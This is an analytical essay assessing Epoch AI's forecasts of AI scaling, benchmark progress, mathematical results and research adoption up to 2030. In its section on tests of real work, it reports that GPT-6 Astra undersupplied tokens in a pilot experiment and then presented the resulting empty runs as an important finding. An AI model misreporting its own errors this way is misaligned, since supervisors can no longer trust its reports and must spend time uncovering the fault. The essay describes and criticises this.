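To show that such volumes are feasible, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024. That is 37 trillion a year, about the size of Llama 4 Behemoth's dataset, but less than 1% of what the trend requires in 2030. Output has risen greatly since. The world's newest Nvidia chips in 2026 could generate 500 million tokens per second by the low estimate, enough to produce 4 × 10^15 tokens in about 100 days.

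The number of tokens is thus unlikely to be the limit, but their usefulness may be. Epoch AI acknowledges that a model may not produce examples of skills it lacks, because the text it generates reflects what it has already learned. Automatic checking works well for software with tests, but less well for a legal argument or a research plan, which another model has to judge. Hard problems with checkable answers therefore become the scarce resource. A shortage of text need not stop developers from using 10^29 FLOP, but it will probably push more of that compute into reasoning training, where the returns are disputed.

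### Meanings of "hitting a wall"

Epoch AI separates several claims made by critics who say that AI scaling is "hitting a wall." The most drastic is that scaling laws, the measured relationships between training compute and a model's accuracy in predicting the next token, have failed. Epoch AI found little public evidence of this.

Epoch AI cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as evidence against a weaker claim, that models' predictions still improve as expected but their performance on useful tasks disappoints. GPT-4.5 was one of the first models trained with far more compute than GPT-4. It scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, and 26% higher on a set of difficult mathematics problems. Across many models, ten times more compute had recently raised these scores by 14% and 19%, respectively.

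Both gains match what the trend would predict for about 25 times more compute. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so nobody outside the company can check whether that was the actual ratio. The comparison is good evidence against a sudden stop in returns, but it is too imprecise to detect a moderate decline.

Others mean only that the money, power, chips and data for further scaling are becoming harder to find, and Epoch AI agrees. Still others expect longer reasoning to replace larger training runs. Epoch AI responds by pointing to the trade-off between training and inference.

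### Ord's case against reinforcement learning

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reasoning training uses compute inefficiently. This training relies on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model works through a problem and learns from whether the result was right. A long attempt may provide only one piece of feedback, whereas in pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text, it gets feedback on every token. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

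His main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. When o1 used 100 times more compute to answer, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times more compute for RL, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more RL compute. The successor model, o3, fits the pattern, as its score rose from 26% to 88% when RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

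At first, RL used only about 1% as much compute as pretraining, so a tenfold increase barely changed the total. By July 2025, xAI had reportedly used as much compute for RL as for pretraining on Grok 4. From that level, another tenfold increase in RL would multiply total training compute by 5.5. Ord estimates that RL compute would have to grow a million-fold to give the same improvement as one GPT generation, which took about 100 times more pretraining compute.

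These ratios affect how much a run of 10^29 FLOP would improve a model. If half of Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP went to RL and a developer in 2030 devoted all the additional compute to RL, RL compute would grow about 400-fold. By Ord's estimate, that would improve the model by less than half a GPT generation. Using the same compute for pretraining would improve it by about 1.3 generations, provided there was enough good data. Training compute could therefore grow as forecast while models improved much less than past scaling suggests.

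Ord's companion essay, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compares Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he assumed it was built on. The reasoning model gained 34 percentage points on difficult mathematics problems. Only 6 of these remained when both models wrote answers of equal length, and the other 28 came from reasoning up to 30 times longer. Longer reasoning accounted for 82% of the gain on these problems, 63% on GPQA and 92% on a mock version of AIME. A developer pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

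Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning explains much of the progress, but disputes the 10,000-fold figure and the claim that the cost will last. OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. Better algorithms can also change the result. In one study, scores rose more than twice as steeply with a newer RL method as with GRPO, an established one, although at a much smaller scale. If the same held for frontier models, the 400-fold increase in RL would bring almost a full GPT generation of progress on Ord's other assumptions.

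Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5–10 times a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of the FrontierMath problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Longer reasoning cannot explain that improvement. It also did not clearly require a larger training run, if the AI Futures Project is right that none had exceeded GPT-4.5's by early 2026. Better training methods are the most likely source, which supports Epoch AI's optimism about capabilities but weakens its argument that compute is the main cause of improvement.

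A task that AI first manages in late 2029 could still be too expensive for routine use in 2030, even if prices fall quickly. Epoch AI imagines a software task that AI can first complete for $50,000. At the fastest rate of decline, the price would be $5,000 after a year and $500 after two. Prices may fall more slowly for work outside benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in varied work.

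## Turning benchmark scores into forecasts about research work

Larger training runs help science only if the resulting models can do useful work. To forecast that work, Epoch AI extrapolates record scores on several benchmarks towards 100%, then considers what a system that passes each one could do for a researcher. The projected scores have held up well since September 2025, and AI has moved far ahead of them in mathematics, but the link between scores and daily work is weaker.

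### Fitting the curve

For each benchmark, Epoch AI keeps only the scores of models that plausibly held the record when they came out. It rescales them so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25%, so a raw score of 62.5% becomes 0.5. It then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the scores over time and reads off the date at which the curve comes close to 1:

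s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here s is the rescaled score at time t, t₀ is the date when the score reaches 0.5, and k sets the steepness. Converting each score to its log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), turns the curve into a straight line that rises by k every year.

Suppose the top score on a benchmark rises from 33% to 70% in a year. The log-odds go from −0.71 to 0.85, so k is about 1.56. The line reaches 90% (log-odds of 2.20) after another 0.9 years, 95% (2.94) after about 1.35 years, and 99% after 2.4 years. The date on which AI "solves" a benchmark therefore depends a good deal on what score counts as solved.

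The forecast also depends on which data points the curve is fitted to. OpenAI's o3 raised the record on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% at the end of 2024, and a year later the record was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's analysis of a forecasting survey. A curve through 2% and 40.7% reaches 95% in about December 2026, while one that starts from 24% reaches it in the spring of 2030. Epoch AI's fits use more than two points, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

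A further weakness is that the curve always rises towards a perfect score, because record scores can only go up and the formula fixes the ceiling at 1. The method can therefore estimate when AI will master a test, but it cannot predict that scores will level off at, say, 60%. Epoch AI draws a 90% prediction interval around each curve and warns that the real uncertainty is larger.

This calculation doesn't include compute, although the forecast's main argument is that compute drives progress. The only link between the two is the assumption that developers will keep adding compute, data and better algorithms as they have in recent years. On the science benchmark GPQA, differences in training compute account for only 45% of the variation between models' scores. If chips ran short in 2028, someone would have to revise the dates by hand. A correct date would also be little evidence that compute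 caused the progress.

### The forecasts and the results so far

| Test or task | Forecast of September 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software bugs | solved in 2026 | 95.0% in June 2026; forecast met |
| RE-Bench: AI research engineering tasks of about eight hours | solved in 2027 | 1.13 at the end of 2025, or 75% of the assumed maximum; on trend at that point |
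| FrontierMath: hard mathematics problems with checkable answers | solved as early as 2027 | 98% on the hardest tier by October 2026; ahead of forecast |
| Proving substantive theorems without help | plausible before 2030 | achieved by July 2026 |
| ProtocolQA: open-ended questions about laboratory protocols | solved by 2030 | undecided |
| PoseBusters: predicting how a small molecule fits a protein | solved in the next few years | undecided |

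Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which led a public leaderboard on 16 June 2026, achieved the SWE-bench score (Digital Applied, 2026). Epoch AI cites estimates that 5–10% of the benchmark's problems are flawed, so there is little room above 95%. The forecast came true after slow progress in 2025, when the record rose only from 71.7% to 80.9%. At that pace, measured in log-odds, it would not have reached 95% until the end of 2028. Solving the benchmark is a modest engineering achievement, because almost all of its 500 problems are small bugs in one or two files.

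The RE-Bench projection is sensitive to the assumed ceiling. Nobody knows the highest possible score, so Epoch AI set it at 1.5, where 1 is the level of human experts. It expected the choice to matter little. With that ceiling, a curve through the records at the end of 2024 and 2025 (0.61 and 1.13) reaches 95% of the ceiling in March 2027, in line with the forecast. The survey analysis gives a theoretical maximum of 1.82, which moves the date to January 2028.

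A survey offers some independent support for extrapolating benchmark scores over short periods. AI Digest, a publication that explains AI developments, asked 421 people to predict the highest scores at the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were 1.1 for RE-Bench and 40% for FrontierMath, both almost exactly right. They did worst on Cybench, a set of professional hacking challenges, where they expected 62% and models reached 82%. Epoch AI thinks one reason is that some forecasters reasoned from the tasks' difficulty instead of extending the trend.

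In biology the evidence is indirect. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that 35 of 322 proteins (11%) designed with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 bound to their targets in the laboratory. GPT-6.2 is a general-purpose model, whereas the best results in the field had come from specialised systems such as AlphaFold. But designing a protein that binds is a different task from the docking that PoseBusters measures, and with about nine in ten designs failing, laboratory testing is still necessary. Epoch AI had noted that methods improving on docking benchmarks struggled with arbitrary pairs of proteins, so it gave a longer and less certain timeline for predicting those interactions.

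Epoch AI gives no date for weather forecasting because AI already matches or beats conventional methods from hours to weeks ahead, in some cases by 10–30%. Google DeepMind's GenCast produces a forecast in eight minutes on one chip, while leading conventional models take hours on a supercomputer. AI systems still learn from historical records that conventional models helped to reconstruct, so they extend the older methods more than they replace them. Epoch AI expects the next gains in predicting rare events such as hurricanes, and considers data access the main obstacle.

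### Mathematics moved faster than the forecast

For mathematics, Epoch AI firmly predicted an AI assistant that would flesh out proof sketches, find relevant results and help turn informal proofs into formal ones that a computer can check. Its example of a task on which AI had not yet shown much improvement was proving a substantive new theorem autonomously. Because there were no scores to extrapolate, Epoch AI could say only that this was plausible before 2030.

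AI systems reached that point within ten months. By July 2026, they had made "significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics", according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*. Its example is the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI then used an internal version of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, to solve ten open problems. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

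On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, and it withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The manuscripts cover 372 of roughly 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given to an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

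On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI's success did not come only from disproving false conjectures.

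These results are consistent with the forecast, which Epoch AI presented as a minimum. But a university that planned its mathematics department around that minimum would have been badly unprepared. The minimum could be just as misleading for other tasks that lacked a usable benchmark in 2025, such as building a new database from a general description of what it should do.

Some of the obstacles Epoch AI listed also turned out smaller than it feared. It suggested that many branches of mathematics might have too few papers for a model to learn from. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes how a technique from two specialised papers, one of them his own, appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two entirely different problems. Epoch AI also saw little real-world success with formal proofs in 2025 and thought mathematicians might have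 to change their habits before AI became widely useful. A year later, 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete formal proof.

FrontierMath gave a poor picture of what remained to be done. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier, which leaves almost nothing to measure. But OpenAI's October model produced results on only about 9% of the open problems it received. A model can answer nearly every question on a hard test with known answers and still fail on most research problems, even while solving more of them than mathematicians usually do in years.

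Epoch AI expected new mathematics to take years to reach applied research, and so far this has been right. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he has no doubt that some of the ideas will prove useful once mathematicians understand them.

### The 10–20% productivity estimate

Epoch AI bases its minimum gain of 10–20% for non-experimental research on studies of software developers. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports three field experiments with developers who used Copilot, a coding assistant that suggests the next lines of a program. Epoch AI treats the result as a starting point because the measurements began in late 2023 and AI has improved greatly since then.

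The wider evidence is mixed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush, Barnes and Rein, 2025) reviewed seven studies. Six found that AI raised speed or output by 20–70%, and one found that it slowed developers down by 20%. Epoch AI concedes that this last study arguably has the most thorough methodology.

Given that result, 10–20% is better described as a cautious central estimate than as a minimum. It lies at or below the bottom of the range in the six favourable studies, but well above the result of the seventh. Applying results from programmers to scientists adds uncertainty, and Epoch AI knew of no systematic study of mathematicians' productivity. Copilot in 2023 completed snippets of code, and even the assistants of early 2025 were much weaker than the models of 2026, so neither the gains nor the slowdown measured with those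 earlier tools applies directly to the newer ones.

The restriction to non-experimental work also means that researchers who run experiments gain less overall. Suppose a biologist spends half her time on experiments and half at a desk, and AI makes her 20% more productive at the desk. The same desk work then takes 42% of her former working time instead of 50%, and her overall productivity rises by only 9%. A theorist who does no experiments would gain the full 20%.

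### Tests of real work

Two newer tests measure more directly whether AI can replace a person's work. One, the Remote Labor Index, gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

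These scores now seem much weaker evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice than they did a year earlier. Applying Epoch AI's own method to the scores of 2.5% and 41.3% gives a forecast that the index will pass 90% in the second half of 2027. Two points are too few for a reliable forecast, but they do show that scores on a test of paid work can rise as steeply as those on an academic benchmark.

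Epoch AI's test of AI models on its own staff's tasks is closer to the desk research that the forecast describes. Anson Ho began it in February 2026 by trying to hand his job to AI agents, which failed every task. In October, his colleagues gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and marked the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements.

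A result that meets 65% of the requirements still fails, because a person has to find and correct the rest. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Such an error can take a supervisor longer to find and fix than a missing paragraph, because the report looks complete. The agents did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement.

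By 17 November, AI models still did not meet the employee standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks, and all fell short. This contrasts sharply with the benchmark table, but the test covers only one organisation and few tasks. The researchers also removed a basic charting task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that AI has mastered keeps the test difficult, but it also makes models more likely to fail all the tasks that remain.

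### How quickly research would adopt AI

Critics often object that forecasts of this kind neglect how technologies spread. A laboratory or company has to reorganise its work around a new tool, learn when to trust it and satisfy regulators, which can take longer than developing the tool. Epoch AI acknowledges that economists often accuse technologists of overestimating the importance of their technology.

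Epoch AI examines four obstacles in each field: reliability, fitting AI into existing work, cost, and specialist data. It sees no serious obstacle in software, where programmers can check results quickly and mistakes usually have minor consequences. It rates molecular prediction much worse, because errors have serious consequences and are hard to detect, and new data requires experiments.

Drug approval is the clearest case because a new drug typically spends eight years in trials and approval. One that entered trials in September 2025 would reach patients in about 2033. Drugs approved by 2030 were therefore already in trials when Epoch AI wrote its forecast, and better models cannot change how they were discovered. AI could shorten the stage before trials, which one study put at a median of 28 years for a new kind of target. It could also reduce failures in trials. There are three trial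 phases, and about half of the candidates that enter each phase fail, so 12.5% pass all three. If AI raised the success rate in each phase from 50% to 60%, 21.6% would pass, but the benefit would come well after 2030.

This answers the objection for medicine, where the length of trials sets the pace, though less completely for desk work. Epoch AI expects highly capable AI systems to be in use at scale by 2030, but adds that their full effect on several sciences may come later. So when Epoch AI says that AI "will be able to" do a task by 2030, it is not predicting that most researchers will be using AI for that task by then.

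Epoch AI checks whether there would be enough chips for AI to be widely used. The world has about three billion workers, who work roughly a third of the time and could do a quarter of their tasks remotely. Giving each of them an H100 for those tasks would take 250 million chips, somewhat less than half the stock Epoch projects for 2030. Wide adoption is therefore physically possible by then, though the chip shortage of 2026 suggests that demand may grow faster than this average implies.

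Adoption since 2025 has been quick by some measures. In October 2026, 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using language models, nearly as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The participants in AI Digest's survey, who were unusually optimistic about AI, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Neither measure shows how much more research gets done. A scientist may, for example, acknowledge a model that only corrected her English.

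Hong and colleagues suggest why benchmark scores can rise for years with little visible economic effect. While a model's work falls short of the required standard, an employer still needs someone to check and fix it, so a rise in score from 50% to 65% saves only some of that person's time. Once the model meets the standard, the employer can hand over the whole task. If this is right, the effects on research will arrive task by task and fairly suddenly, and their timing will be hard to predict from a smooth curve of average scores.
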